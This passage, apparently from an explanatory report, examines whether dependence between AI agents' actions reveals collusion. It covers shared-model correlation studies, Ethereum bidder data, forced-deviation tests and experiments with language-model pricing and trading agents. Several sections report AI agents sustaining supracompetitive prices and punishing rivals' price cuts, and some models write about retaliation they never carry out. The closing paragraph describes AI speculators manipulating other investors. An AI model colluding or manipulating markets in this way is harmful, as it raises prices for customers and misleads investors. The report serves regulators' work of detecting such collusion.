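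The strength of this dependence is the share of the remaining variation that the shops have in common. Suppose each shop's adjusted price changes have a variance of 1, with 0.2 coming from the model's habits and 0.8 from sources that differ between the shops. The residual correlation is then 0.2, which corresponds to about 0.03 bits of mutual information. One source of difference is the prompt, the instructions that each shop gives the model. Another is chance, because a language model assigns a probability to each possible output and draws one at random. A setting called *temperature* controls how often it picks less likely outputs. Each agent makes its own draws, so a higher temperature adds variation that the shops don't share.

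If an investigator knew everything the agents read and exactly how the model responds to it, the only remaining variation in the agents' actions would come from separate random draws, and the conditional mutual information between those actions would be zero. In practice, investigators approximate the model with a regression, and any part of the model's response that the regression misses can look like a link between the agents.

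### Is this coordination?

Tacit coordination requires agents to adjust to one another, so two copies of a model that only respond alike to the same notice are not coordinating. On this view, the shared model is another common cause of their similar behavior, along with the notice. Agents can converge without any contact. *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (2026) cites simulations of five-agent trading teams in which isolated agents converged as much as communicating ones.

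Similar behavior by agents that share a model may be coordination, because an agent can adjust to a rival it cannot observe if it can guess what the rival will do. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* by giving 16 language models and a group of people open-ended tasks, such as naming any city. Some subjects only had to give a valid answer, some were rewarded for matching another subject, and some were rewarded for differing. Even without a reward for matching, every model matched a copy of itself more often than people matched each other. The paper calls this baseline similarity *primary monoculture*, and any change in similarity in response to incentives *strategic monoculture*.

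When players were rewarded for matching, copies of the same model gave the same answer 72 per cent of the time on average, compared with 31 per cent for people. When players were rewarded for differing, copies still gave the same answer 27 per cent of the time, compared with 3.5 per cent for people. The models agreed more often when matching was rewarded, so they were responding to the other player as well as to the question. They did this without exchanging messages or seeing the other player's answer, which fits the definition of tacit coordination. But naming a city is very different from setting a price, and these models knew that another player's answer affected their reward.

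Competing firms often have a reason to make different choices. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) gives the example of drug companies that all use the same algorithm to rank compounds. Only one company can patent each compound, so they would not all pursue the top-ranked one. The 27 per cent figure suggests that agents built on the same model may be bad at making different choices, even when doing so is in their owners' interest.

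A shared model can also link agents through its provider's updates. *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyses a theoretical market in which two sellers take price recommendations from one AI model, and the provider updates the model using feedback from both. If the model's outputs follow its underlying tendency closely enough, prices can settle at either a competitive or a higher level, depending on where that tendency began. In this market, one seller's results change the model, which then changes the other seller's price, although neither watches the other.

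Two copies of a model that only read the same news are not coordinating, but copies that reason about a rival or learn from the pooled results of competitors may be. Their action series could look much the same in all of these cases. A test that examines one agent's record at a time cannot detect a pattern that exists only in how several agents' actions combine.

### Sixty bidding agents

In *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much dependence a shared model produces. They gave each of 20 language models from 19 developers three different prompts, making 60 agents. The agents bid for the same series of invented orders in an auction where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. They bid in 200 rounds at each of five temperatures. Sixty pairs of agents shared a model, and the other 1,710 did not.

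The six recorded features of each order were its size, volatility, urgency and complexity, the number of competing bidders, and the spread between the quoted buying and selling prices. Xu and colleagues removed the effects of these features from the bids at three levels of control. The loosest used a linear regression on size and volatility alone, and the next used all six features. The strictest added the square of each feature and the product of each pair, so that it could fit curved responses and the combined effects of features. It also predicted each bid from a regression fitted to other rounds, so that it would not fit the noise in the bids it was adjusting. At a temperature of 0.3, the average residual correlations were as follows.

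| Control | Same model | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, two features | +0.110 | +0.023 |
| Linear, all six features | +0.059 | +0.000 |
| All six, with squares and products | +0.053 | +0.0001 |

The loosest control leaves some correlation even between different models, because the agents also respond to features the control leaves out. The strictest control removes practically all of the correlation between different models but leaves a correlation of +0.053 between agents that share a model, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.030 to 0.078. This is an average, and the results for individual developers under the same control ranged from +0.17 to −0.05.

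A correlation of 0.053 is very weak, equivalent to about 0.002 bits of mutual information. An investigator with one pair of agents would need roughly 2,800 rounds for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Xu and colleagues found it with 200 rounds because they could average over 60 pairs, which a regulator with only two suspects cannot do.

The correlation also fell as temperature rose. These are the same-model figures under the strictest control.

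| Temperature | Residual correlation | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | +0.070 | −0.025 to +0.154 |
| 0.3 | +0.053 | +0.030 to +0.078 |
| 0.6 | +0.009 | −0.025 to +0.031 |
| 1.0 | −0.008 | −0.032 to +0.014 |
| 1.4 | −0.004 | −0.024 to +0.015 |

Only the interval at temperature 0.3 excludes zero. This result is unlikely to be due to chance, because it remains significant after correction for testing five temperatures, and the downward trend was significant under all three controls. Still, at temperatures of 0.6 and above, the experiment gives no clear evidence that sharing a model affects bidding. Xu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require a higher temperature. This would make each agent's bids noisier. In the experiment, the spread of bids rose from 10.1 at the lowest temperature to 18.1 at the highest.

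### Agreement between different models

Whether two firms can become independent by choosing different model suppliers may depend on the task. The near-zero correlation between different models in auctions suggests that they can. But in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast the answers to 568 questions that had already been resolved, and the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Xu and colleagues argue that the results differ because competent forecasters all approach the same truth, while an auction has no single right bid.

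The way Spiro measures error probably explains much of the contrast too. An error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so the same outcome enters every model's error. If half of the events happen, two forecasters who independently pick probabilities at random between 0 and 1 will have errors with a correlation of 0.75. A correlation of 0.77 is therefore weak evidence that the models share flaws.

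Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, provide a better comparison, because they gave the same questions to pairs that shared a model and pairs that did not. The questions came from a test of common misconceptions, which may make all the correlations higher than usual. Errors had a correlation of 0.68 within a model and 0.40 between models. To show what this costs, they calculate an effective number of independent forecasters,

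N_eff = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ],

where N is the number of agents and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten agents on one model are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten agents on different models about 2.2. Adding more copies barely helps, because the number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is about 1.5 for a single model.

Begin and colleagues trace much of the similarity to preference training, a late stage of development that makes a model more likely to give the kind of answer its developer prefers. In one model with 8 billion parameters, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54 with little change in accuracy. At 1.5 the correlation fell to 0.21, but accuracy had dropped from 71 to 62 per cent, a loss that few trading firms would accept to make their models less correlated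 with others.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026) studied trading decisions in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* by giving seven models the same 64 market scenarios. They removed each model's response to the gap between the market price and the asset's true value, then measured how strongly the remaining parts of the models' decisions were correlated. The correlation was higher among more capable models, and sharing a provider made no significant difference. This doesn't contradict the auction results, because two models from the same provider are still different models.

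Their control was also loose. The scenarios varied in recent price trends, volatility and analysts' opinions as well, and capable models may simply respond to these in similar, sensible ways. The result also rests on 21 pairs from only seven models, so the pairs are not independent. Still, the result is a reason not to rely too heavily on the figure of +0.0001. Many of the models in the auction experiment were small or old, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and stronger ones may have more in common.

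### Ordinary bidders in the Ethereum block auction

Xu and colleagues measured dependence in a working market on Ethereum, a public blockchain. Companies called block builders assemble transactions into blocks and bid to have their block added to the chain. The data cover 24 days and 77,684 bids from 39 bidders. Public information left 44.5 per cent of the variation between bidders unexplained, and the researchers measured the correlation between each pair of bidders in this unexplained part.

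Ordinary bidders on Ethereum are far from independent, so a screen for suspicious pairs needs a much higher correlation threshold than chance alone would require. For independent bidders with 20,000 shared rounds, a threshold of about 0.026 would be enough, even after a correction for the number of pairs. On Ethereum, one pair in 20 had a correlation above about 0.91, so a screen that flags only 5 per cent of pairs has to start there. The threshold fell to 0.81 after Xu and colleagues removed pairs that public labels linked to one operator. It fell to 0.50 after they also removed pairs that submitted their bids at nearly the same moments, which is still about 20 times the threshold for independent bidders.

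Xu and colleagues compared samples of 100 and 3,000 rounds from 55 pairs with long shared records. With the larger sample, the correlation that one pair in 20 exceeded fell from 0.153 to 0.028 in shuffled records, but only from 0.910 to 0.893 in the real records. The real correlations therefore remain high even when measured more precisely. The dependence that a shared model produced in the laboratory, at +0.053, would be impossible to pick out in such a market.

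"Ordinary" here means only that nobody has linked the two bidders. Xu and colleagues could not verify that these bidders were competing honestly. If some were colluding, a threshold based on their behaviour would be too high because the collusion would count as normal.

Factor adjustment, which subtracts patterns that many bidders share, helped little. Subtracting the five strongest patterns removed 85.8 per cent of the variance but left a threshold of +0.825. The adjustment cannot remove a link that only two bidders share, such as common infrastructure. It also roughly doubled the level that shuffled records reached, from 0.114 to 0.233, which made real links harder to distinguish from chance.

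In one comparison, merging identities known to share an operator lowered the threshold only from +0.916 to +0.905, even though many of the strongest links come from shared operation. One operator ran six bidding identities, and pairs of identities under the same operator had a median correlation of +0.906. One reason merging had so little effect is that the operator labels are incomplete. One of the two sets of labels identifies builders only through blocks they have won, so it misses any builder that never won. Together, the two sets covered 9 of the 39 bidders in the 24-day data. The timing filter lowered the threshold more, but it assumes that bidders who submit together share infrastructure. If some of them are real competitors, the figure of +0.50 is too low.

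Running several identities is common and lawful, but it can look exactly like a conspiracy. Five pairs of identities, each pair belonging to a single operator, had correlations of up to +0.992 and almost never took the leading bid from each other. An investigator who didn't know this might well conclude that the identities in each pair had agreed not to compete.

The block builders are not language models. Xu and colleagues measured the effect of a shared model in one setting and the background dependence in another, and link the two by argument. The Ethereum thresholds show how bad the problem can be in one unusual auction. A market for coffee machines could have much less background dependence, or more, so an investigator would have to measure it.

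### Counting decision-makers

Xu and colleagues know of no behavioural statistic that distinguishes a conspiracy from lawful shared operation. They propose that regulators instead ask how many independent decision-makers a market contains. They measure this with the *Herfindahl index*, the sum of the squared market shares, which equals 1/n when n bidders have equal shares. They calculated it from each bidder's share of leading bids on a single day. The last column converts the index into the equivalent number of equal-sized bidders.

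| Counting rule | Units | Herfindahl index | Equal-sized bidders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every identity separately | 40 | 0.0655 | 15.3 |
| Known operators merged | 23 | 0.2277 | 4.4 |
| Bidders with similar behaviour also merged | 20 | 0.2782 | 3.6 |

A market that seems to have the equivalent of 15 bidders effectively has about four. A regulator can use this finding without proving intent.

The count depends on how accurately the rule merges bidders. A rule that merged any pair with a correlation above 0.80 found 95.8 per cent of the known same-operator pairs but wrongly flagged 5.4 per cent of the other pairs. In a market of 40 bidders, that rate could produce about 40 false matches. The known pairs also came from only six operators. When Xu and colleagues grouped bidders by behaviour alone, the index rose by between 42 and 143 per cent, depending on the settings. One setting split a single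 operator's identities and merged two separate operators. Behaviour is therefore better used to fill gaps in ownership records than to replace them.

A shared model should not count in the same way as a shared operator. By the N_eff formula, two identities under one operator, with a correlation of 0.906, count as 1.05 independent bidders, while two agents that share only a model, with a correlation of 0.053, count as 1.9. In the auction experiment, rivals who shared a model acted almost independently once the order features were taken into account.

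Counting the models in use can also mislead, because not every agent trades. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, simulated markets with five agents from each of three model families, Llama, Qwen and Mistral. When they replaced a factual announcement of layoffs with a more explanatory one, the Mistral agents' share of orders rose from 17.5 to 57.4 per cent, although the mix of installed models had not changed.

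Agents can also respond to each other when they run on different models. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) simulated pricing markets with four firms and reports that, excluding markets with GPT agents, prices settled in 52 of 60 runs with a single model and 50 of 60 with two models. In markets where two of the four firms used GPT, prices rarely settled, because the GPT agents kept moving towards their rivals' prices and the rivals kept responding.

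### When reliance on one model threatens a market

The best field evidence on shared models comes from outages. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) compares 21 ChatGPT outages during US trading hours in 2023 and 2024 with the same times on the five previous trading days. Small investors' trading volume fell by 5.6 per cent during the outages. The strongest pattern shared across stocks accounted for 11.4 per cent of the variation in five-minute returns, down from 17.0 per cent, and market-wide volatility was 27.5 per cent lower. We would expect these changes if the model had been a common driver of trading. But the users were people asking for advice, not autonomous agents, and the study had no records of individual accounts. The fall in trading may also explain some of the reduction in shared price movements and volatility.

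Agents that respond in the same way can make prices more or less accurate, depending on the information they receive. Ross and colleagues simulated a market for one asset and gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random with language-model agents. When the agents received an accurate estimate of the asset's value, the price stayed closer to that value as the agents' share of the market grew. The researchers then gave every agent eight comments per round claiming that the estimate was 25 to 30 per cent too high. The average pricing error in a market of only language-model agents was then five to seven times as large as in a market of only random traders.

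The random traders' mistakes partly cancelled out, while the agents all made the same mistake. However, the comments included an instruction to trade on the lower value, and each market used only one model. The experiment therefore shows the danger of a shared false signal, but it does not test whether a mixture of models would have made the same mistake.

In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) simulates AI agents that manage clients' savings. In September 2026, one provider accounted for 80.5 per cent of chatbot use worldwide. At that level of concentration, however many agents there are, their opinions are about as diverse as those of 2.0 independent investors. Spreading clients evenly over a very large number of providers would raise this number only to 3.5, because different providers' models also agree with one another.

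Concentration mattered most when one provider's model went wrong. A false pessimistic signal that reached only the dominant provider's agents pushed the market down by as much as 1.05 per cent, compared with 0.19 per cent when it reached only the agents of one of ten equal providers. When the signal reached every provider, the market fell by about 1.2 per cent however clients were distributed, so diversity did not protect against false news that affected all the models.

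In the simulation, provider concentration had almost no effect on market-wide selling in ordinary conditions. Moving from the current shares to ten equal providers changed the size of the rare, severe falls by 0.2 per cent, well within the margin of error. The agents' opinions mostly moved money from one stock to another, which crowded them into the same stocks but produced little market-wide selling. The severe falls came from automatic risk rules, such as selling shares when volatility rises. Giving clients different settings for these rules reduced the falls by 52 per cent. These percentages are rough because Kohli's agents follow fixed formulas and are not language models, and because the assumed agreement between providers comes from Ross and colleagues' small sample.

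The distinction between opinions and risk rules is still useful to an investigator. Agents built on different models, for firms that have never dealt with each other, may sell in the same minute because each has a rule to cut its holdings when volatility passes 20 per cent. An investigator would find this shared cause in the agents' risk settings, but not in a list of which model each firm uses.

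## Does dependence between actions indicate collusion?

If two pricing agents' actions are still dependent after an investigator has ruled out every common driver, shared model and shared operator, that is evidence that the agents are coupled, but competitors are coupled too. Collusion also requires prices above the competitive level, as in the definition used in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), an experiment with language-model sellers. Measures of dependence don't measure the price level, so at best they can detect coordination. How well they do that depends on how honest agents would behave in the same setting.

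### Where dependence is a good sign of collusion

The best evidence for the method comes from games. Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2022), in *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games*, measured the mutual information between players' actions in repeated rock-paper-scissors and in poker. They define collusion as two or more players covertly cooperating at the expense of the others. Mutual information was a good indicator of collusion in both games, and in rock-paper-scissors it detected varying levels of collusion.

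A three-player version of rock-paper-scissors shows how dependence between actions can reveal collusion. Suppose that whenever exactly two different gestures appear, each loser pays one point and the winners share the points. If everyone chooses at random, each player breaks even on average. If two players secretly agree never to show the same gesture, the third loses a sixth of a point per round on average, whatever it plays. Each colluder still shows rock, paper and scissors equally often and in no particular order, so neither player's own record looks odd. But their gestures never match, whereas independent random choices would match in a third of rounds. The mutual information between their gestures is 0.585 bits.

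The colluders could make detection harder by coordinating in only some rounds. The table shows how many rounds a standard test at the 5 per cent level would then need to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting them.

| Rounds in which they coordinate | Mutual information (bits) | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.585 | about 25 |
| Half | 0.102 | about 100 |
| One in ten | 0.004 | about 2,400 |

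Rock-paper-scissors suits this method because honest players choose almost independently. Everyone moves at once, the best strategy is random, and no outside news affects the game. Poker suits it less well because honest players' actions also depend on one another. For example, a player who sees a large raise will often fold. An investigator therefore has to compare the dependence between suspects' actions with the level found in honest games instead of with zero. But every hand starts with a new shuffle, so no shared factor pushes the players in the same direction for hours, as a wholesale cost can in a market.

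Some collusion in markets is also visible only as dependence between the bidders' actions. Suppose two bidders compete in a series of auctions in which the highest bidder pays its own bid, and each bids $10 half of the time and $20 otherwise. If they bid independently, the average winning bid is $17.50. If they always bid the same amount, it falls to $15, and the seller loses 14 per cent of its revenue. Either way, each bidder's record is half $10 bids and half $20 bids. The bidders can coordinate without messages by applying the same formula to something public, such as the auction's number.

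Xu and colleagues point out that tests comparing one agent's prices or bids with a competitive benchmark cannot detect this, and that every empirical method they know of for detecting algorithmic collusion is such a test. Mutual information, however, rises from zero to one bit in the example, which is a good reason to measure dependence as well as prices. But dependence alone would flag many pairs with no known link, as the high correlations among ordinary Ethereum bidders show.

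Dependence can even make high prices possible. *The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2024) studies sellers that use *bandit* algorithms to choose between a high and a low price. Such an algorithm records the average profit from each of its own actions and tends to choose the action with the highest average. It has no information about the rival's prices or even the rival's existence.

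Suppose two sellers each earn 0.6 if both charge the high price and 0.3 if both charge the low one. If their prices differ, the cheaper seller earns 1 and the other earns 0. When each seller chooses each price half the time, independently of the other, the high price earns 0.3 on average and the low price 0.65, so both learn to charge the low price. But if they always happen to choose the same price in the same round, the high price earns 0.6 on average and the low price 0.3, so both learn to charge the high price.

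Douglas and colleagues proved that two copies of a deterministic bandit algorithm always end up at the high price. The copies start alike and earn equal profits, so they keep making the same choices. Algorithms that never stop trying random prices don't sustain the high price in the long run, but those that gradually stop sometimes do. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, found that learning agents with no memory of past prices stopped reaching high prices when they updated their prices at different times, because they could no longer settle on a profitable price together.

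An investigator would have to look for this kind of collusion early, while the two copies are still learning. At that stage they switch prices often and always together, so mutual information is high. Later they charge the low price in perhaps one round in 100, still together, and mutual information is only 0.08 bits. If they stop switching altogether, mutual information is zero.

### Collusion without dependence

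Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either series, and a price that never changes has zero entropy. If both coffee-machine shops hold their price at $249 when competition would have brought it down to $199, the mutual information, its rate and the transfer entropy in both directions are zero. Some analysts divide mutual information by entropy, which helps when two agents move rarely but always together, but with constant prices the ratio is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

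Ye (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, found constant collusive prices in simulations of two agents selling an identical product. The agents used *Q-learning*, which keeps a table of the estimated long-run profit from each price in each situation. After each round, an agent updates the entry for the price it just charged. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random. Demand changed randomly each round, and both agents saw current demand and recent prices before setting their own.

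When the agents put a high weight on future profits, they consistently charged the same price, above the competitive level, whether demand was strong or weak. Ye then tested every possible undercut and found that the expected losses were larger than the gains. The agents were therefore colluding by any usual definition, but an observer would measure no dependence between their prices. Competition would drive prices down to cost, which didn't vary, so it would also produce constant prices in this market, and only their level would differ.

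With a moderate weight on the future, the agents charged less when demand was strong, which is when undercutting is most tempting, and more when it was weak. If strong and weak demand were equally likely and each agent had one price for each level of demand, the mutual information between their prices would be one bit, but the conditional mutual information given demand would be zero. An investigator who correctly controlled for demand would conclude that the agents were each responding only to demand. The direction of the price changes is a better clue here, because competitive prices in this market would not fall when demand rises.

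Small details of the software can determine whether collusive prices vary. Ye's agents remembered past prices but not past demand. Adding past demand to their memory changed the usual pricing pattern, although the agents still colluded.

### Competition with strong dependence

A shop with no interest in collusion still has good reason to follow its rival's prices. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, studied a standard simulated market in which customers gradually switch to the cheaper seller. They calculated that a seller interested only in its current profit would respond to a rival's price cut with a cut 29 to 44 per cent as large. In the copying market, B follows 50 per cent of A's changes and the transfer entropy is 0.21 bits. If B followed at these competitive rates instead, the transfer entropy would still be between 0.08 and 0.17 bits.

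Simple repricing software can produce much stronger dependence. Suppose shop A picks $189 or $199 at random every hour, and shop B's software always posts a price one cent below A's last one. The transfer entropy from A to B is one bit, the maximum for a choice between two equally likely prices, but B is simply competing for customers. If both shops used this software and nothing else affected their prices, they would undercut each other by a cent every hour. Transfer entropy would be zero, because each shop's next price could be predicted from its own past prices. The same competitive rule can therefore produce maximum or zero transfer entropy, depending on whether the prices change unpredictably.

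Researchers have used a similar dependence as evidence of collusion between language-model agents. In a 2024 experiment with GPT-4 pricing agents, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer examined whether an agent's price rose and fell with its rival's previous price, as it would if the agent punished price cuts. Tran and Yu repeated the test with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and told it to consider only its current profit. An agent with that goal has no reason to punish price cuts, but its price still rose by 0.21 for each unit increase in its rival's previous price. A positive relationship between the two prices is therefore weak evidence of punishment.

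### Punishment and the forced-deviation test

Economists often distinguish collusion from competition by asking what would happen if one seller cheated. In a cartel, the others would punish the cheater, and the threat of punishment keeps prices high. Most experiments on punishment by AI pricing agents follow a 2020 study by Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello. Their Q-learning agents set prices in the simulated market that Tran and Yu later used. The agents exchanged no messages and had no instructions to cooperate, but they learned to keep prices above the competitive level. They also learned to respond to a price cut with cuts of their own and then return to the high price.

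In this market, a brief punishment can be enough to make a price cut unprofitable. Each unit costs 1 to produce, the competitive price is 1.47, and the monopoly price, which gives the two sellers the highest combined profit, is 1.93. At the monopoly price, each seller earns 0.337 per period. A seller that secretly cuts its price to 1.66 earns 0.412 for one period. If both sellers then charge the competitive price for a single period, they each earn 0.223. Over the two periods, the seller that cut its price earns 0.635, compared with 0.675 if it had kept the monopoly price.

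To find out whether agents would punish cheating, Calvano and colleagues used a *forced-deviation test*. They waited until the agents had finished learning, overrode one agent's price for a single period, and recorded how the other responded. When Tran and Yu repeated this with Q-learning agents, the rival cut its price 1.3 times as much as the cheater had, and the cheater lost money. A seller maximizing only its current profit would have matched less than half of the cut, so it is important to measure the size of the response as well as check whether there was one.

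Language models choose partly at random, which makes one run hard to compare with another. Tran and Yu therefore copied a running market, including the agents' histories and upcoming random draws, and forced a price cut in only one copy. For example, suppose both agents charge 1.81 and one is forced to cut its price to 1.63. A rival that matches the cut will charge 1.63 in the next period of that copy and 1.81 in the other. Apart from occasional computing inconsistencies, any difference between the two copies comes from the cut.

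An ordinary record seldom contains such a test, because a threat that works is rarely carried out. Suppose shop B would answer any price cut by shop A within the hour, but A cuts its price only by mistake, on average once every 500 hours. The transfer entropy from A to B is then 0.021 bits. About 37 per cent of three-week records would contain no cut, and the estimate from those records would be zero. A record with one cut and one response would have a p-value of about 0.002 in a shuffle test, which is too large to be significant after a Bonferroni correction for 780 pairs. Even if the result were significant, the investigator would have only one response from which to judge whether B was punishing A or competing with it.

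Frequent price wars do not necessarily indicate successful collusion either. In one version of Ye's market, only one of the two agents could observe demand. When that agent lowered its price in periods of strong demand, the other treated this as cheating and cut its own price. The resulting price wars spread to periods of weak demand, and both agents ended up charging low prices. An observer would have found much more dependence between their actions during these wars than in the markets where collusion succeeded.

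Agents that are still learning produce more useful records because they sometimes try unusual prices. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* uses these trials as natural experiments to estimate how an agent would behave in situations that seldom arise, and it detected collusion very successfully in simulations of reinforcement-learning agents. If a firm stopped its agent from experimenting before using it in a real market, the record would contain few such trials. An authority could then query the agent's finished pricing policy directly, as *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) proposes.

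*Algorithmic Collusion Detection* also found that some agents keep prices high without responding to their rival. Such an agent punishes itself for cutting its price by charging low prices for a while afterward, which makes the cut unprofitable. Transfer entropy between the agents would be zero even if price cuts were common, and a forced-deviation test that recorded only the rival's response would detect no punishment. The test also has to measure the deviating agent's later profit.

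### Pricing agents built on language models

Recent experiments with language models found similar results, although the papers differ on what counts as collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for prices that settled above the competitive level. Their agents used DeepSeek-R1, an open model that reasons before it answers, and set prices repeatedly without knowing the demand function. The researchers made an agent patient or short-sighted by instructing it to maximise profit over a longer or shorter period. They then varied the agents and measured how far prices rose above the competitive level.

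| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to data | 7% |
| Larger model and smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Patient language model and Q-learning agent that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

These results suggest that collusion between identical agents often weakens when agents differ or when there are more of them. But dependence would not follow the same pattern. When a larger model played a smaller one, the larger model led, the smaller one followed, and they took much longer to settle than two identical agents did. Their record would probably show clear transfer entropy from leader to follower, but prices rose by almost the same amount as with the identical pair. By this definition of collusion,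 the most successful agents are also those whose prices become stable, so the longer they succeed, the less dependence an observer will find in their recent prices.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* gives an example of active pricing without collusive profits. Its four-firm markets used inexpensive models from four developers, with 20 runs of 200 periods for each combination. When all four firms used the same model, Claude agents achieved 79 per cent of the possible gain from competitive to monopoly profits, Gemini agents 72 per cent, DeepSeek agents 24 per cent and GPT agents none. The GPT agents' prices drifted above the monopoly level, where so many customers stopped buying that the firms earned less than a stable cartel would have.

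A map of influence can also mislead an investigator about who benefits, as it could in the markets that mixed models. Gemini agents tended to open with the highest price, and their rivals settled a few cents below it. The Gemini agents earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek agents that undercut them. Once prices had settled, the Gemini agents responded to only about one in five new undercuts by cutting their own price. An investigator who identified the Gemini agent as the leader might wrongly assume that it was enforcing a cartel for its own benefit.

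Tran and Yu argue that high prices alone do not show collusion, because collusion also requires someone to enforce those prices. They trained small language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model becomes more likely to repeat actions that earn a reward. Some agents trained against a rival that always copied their last price. Others trained against a cheater that undercut the monopoly price by 10 to 25 per cent in about half the periods. Tran and Yu then paired each agent with a copy of itself and forced one copy to cut its price by 10 per cent. The table gives the results for one pair of each kind.

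| | Trained against a copying rival | Trained against a cheater |
|---|---|---|
| Usual price, with a cost of 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Profit relative to competition | 1.50 times | 1.49 times |
| Share of the cut that the rival followed | 0% | 100% |
| Effect on the cheater, in periods of competitive profit | +0.39 | −0.18 |

The agents in the first pair had learned that undercutting a copying rival was unprofitable. When paired with a copy of themselves, both kept their prices high, although neither would have punished a cut. The agents in the second pair had learned to match their rival's last price, so a forced cut lost money. Before the forced cut, both pairs charged twice their cost in nearly every period, so any measure of dependence would have been close to zero.

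Enforcement in the second pair was also fragile. Price cuts of up to 5 per cent were profitable even when the rival matched them, and only four of nine training runs produced agents that enforced high prices. With so few runs, the true share could be anywhere from 14 to 79 per cent. The models had only 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, so stronger models might learn more effective punishments.

Tran and Yu also tested a stronger model, GPT-5.2, without training it for the market. It matched a forced 10 per cent price cut in full, whereas a seller maximising its current profit would have matched about 37 per cent of the cut. But it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level. It wrote about price wars or retaliation in 46 per cent of its responses. Some open models also wrote about retaliation but never carried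 it out, so an agent's written reasoning is not a reliable substitute for the test.

Keppo and colleagues defend looking at outcomes because customers pay the higher price whatever caused it, and because nobody can fully explain how a language model reaches its decisions. This is reasonable for measuring harm, but an authority that wants to stop the harm also needs to know the cause, since agents that punish price cuts call for a different remedy from agents that misread their market. Dependence between actions is a poor guide under either definition. Identifying the harm requires an estimate of the competitive price, and identifying enforcement requires evidence of how the agents respond to cheating.

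### Trading agents

Trading agents can collude by placing smaller orders than they would in competition. Suppose two traders learn an asset's true value before anyone else. If they place large orders, the price moves quickly towards that value and their profits shrink. If they both place smaller orders, both can earn more.

Economists often study this with the *Kyle market*, in which the price depends on the total of all orders, including random ones from *noise traders*, who have no information about the asset. In Tran and Yu's version, two informed traders learn v, the difference between the asset's value and its average, and each places an order that is a multiple of v. The multiple is 0.71 when they compete and 0.53 when they form a cartel, and each trader earns an eighth more in the cartel.

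The mutual information between the two traders' orders is the same under competition and under this cartel. The value v has five equally likely levels, and one trader's order reveals v and therefore the other trader's order, so the mutual information is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. Making every order a quarter smaller doesn't change this. If the investigator also knows v, the conditional mutual information is zero in both cases. Dependence between the traders' orders therefore cannot distinguish this cartel from competition, however long the record is. The size of the orders can, but only if the investigator knows v and the usual volume of noise trading.

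*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) found that reinforcement-learning traders can learn to trade less aggressively in two ways. One is a threat of punishment, which they use when there is little noise trading. A trader can't see its rival's order, but an unusual price suggests that the rival traded too aggressively. After such a price, both traders trade aggressively for a while.

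With more noise, the agents hold back because of a bias in how they learn. An aggressive order sometimes does badly only because noise traders moved the price against it. The agent then lowers its estimate of what aggressive orders earn and may never try them often enough to correct that estimate. Two agents with this bias will both trade too little, even though neither threatens the other.

These two mechanisms would produce different patterns in order data. Punishment should appear as periods in which both traders place larger orders relative to v, shortly after an unusual price. Noise traders could occasionally trigger such a period, so the record might contain punishments even if nobody cheated. This would be rare, because the mechanism works when there is little noise. Because both traders react to the same public price, conditioning on that price could remove much of the dependence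 between their orders. With a learning bias, each trader's orders would instead remain the same small multiple of v, whatever the other had done.

Tran and Yu's experiments with forced deviations broadly support this distinction. With ordinary noise, their Q-learning traders moved 86 per cent of the way from competitive to cartel behaviour. When Tran and Yu forced one trader to place a more aggressive order, the other did not respond, and the first trader gained 23 per cent of a period's competitive profit. Agents that considered only current profit, and so could not be deterred by punishment, traded even less. With a tenth of the noise, the other trader did respond to a forced deviation, but too weakly to make it unprofitable.

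Language-model traders can also reach cartel-like profits through a habit. After practising against copies of itself, one small model learned to place an order equal to the value in its prompt. In a market with twice the usual amount of noise trading, that order happened to be close to the cartel's, and the agents earned about 15 per cent more than in competition. The model placed the same orders when it traded alone. With a different amount of noise trading, the same habit could have looked like fierce competition.

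Dou and Goldstein have since studied agents that plan further ahead. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes how informed AI speculators could manipulate investors who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall. In the theoretical model of *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, a few speculators trade aggressively in the same direction to create a bubble or an excessive fall in prices, then unwind their positions together for a profit.

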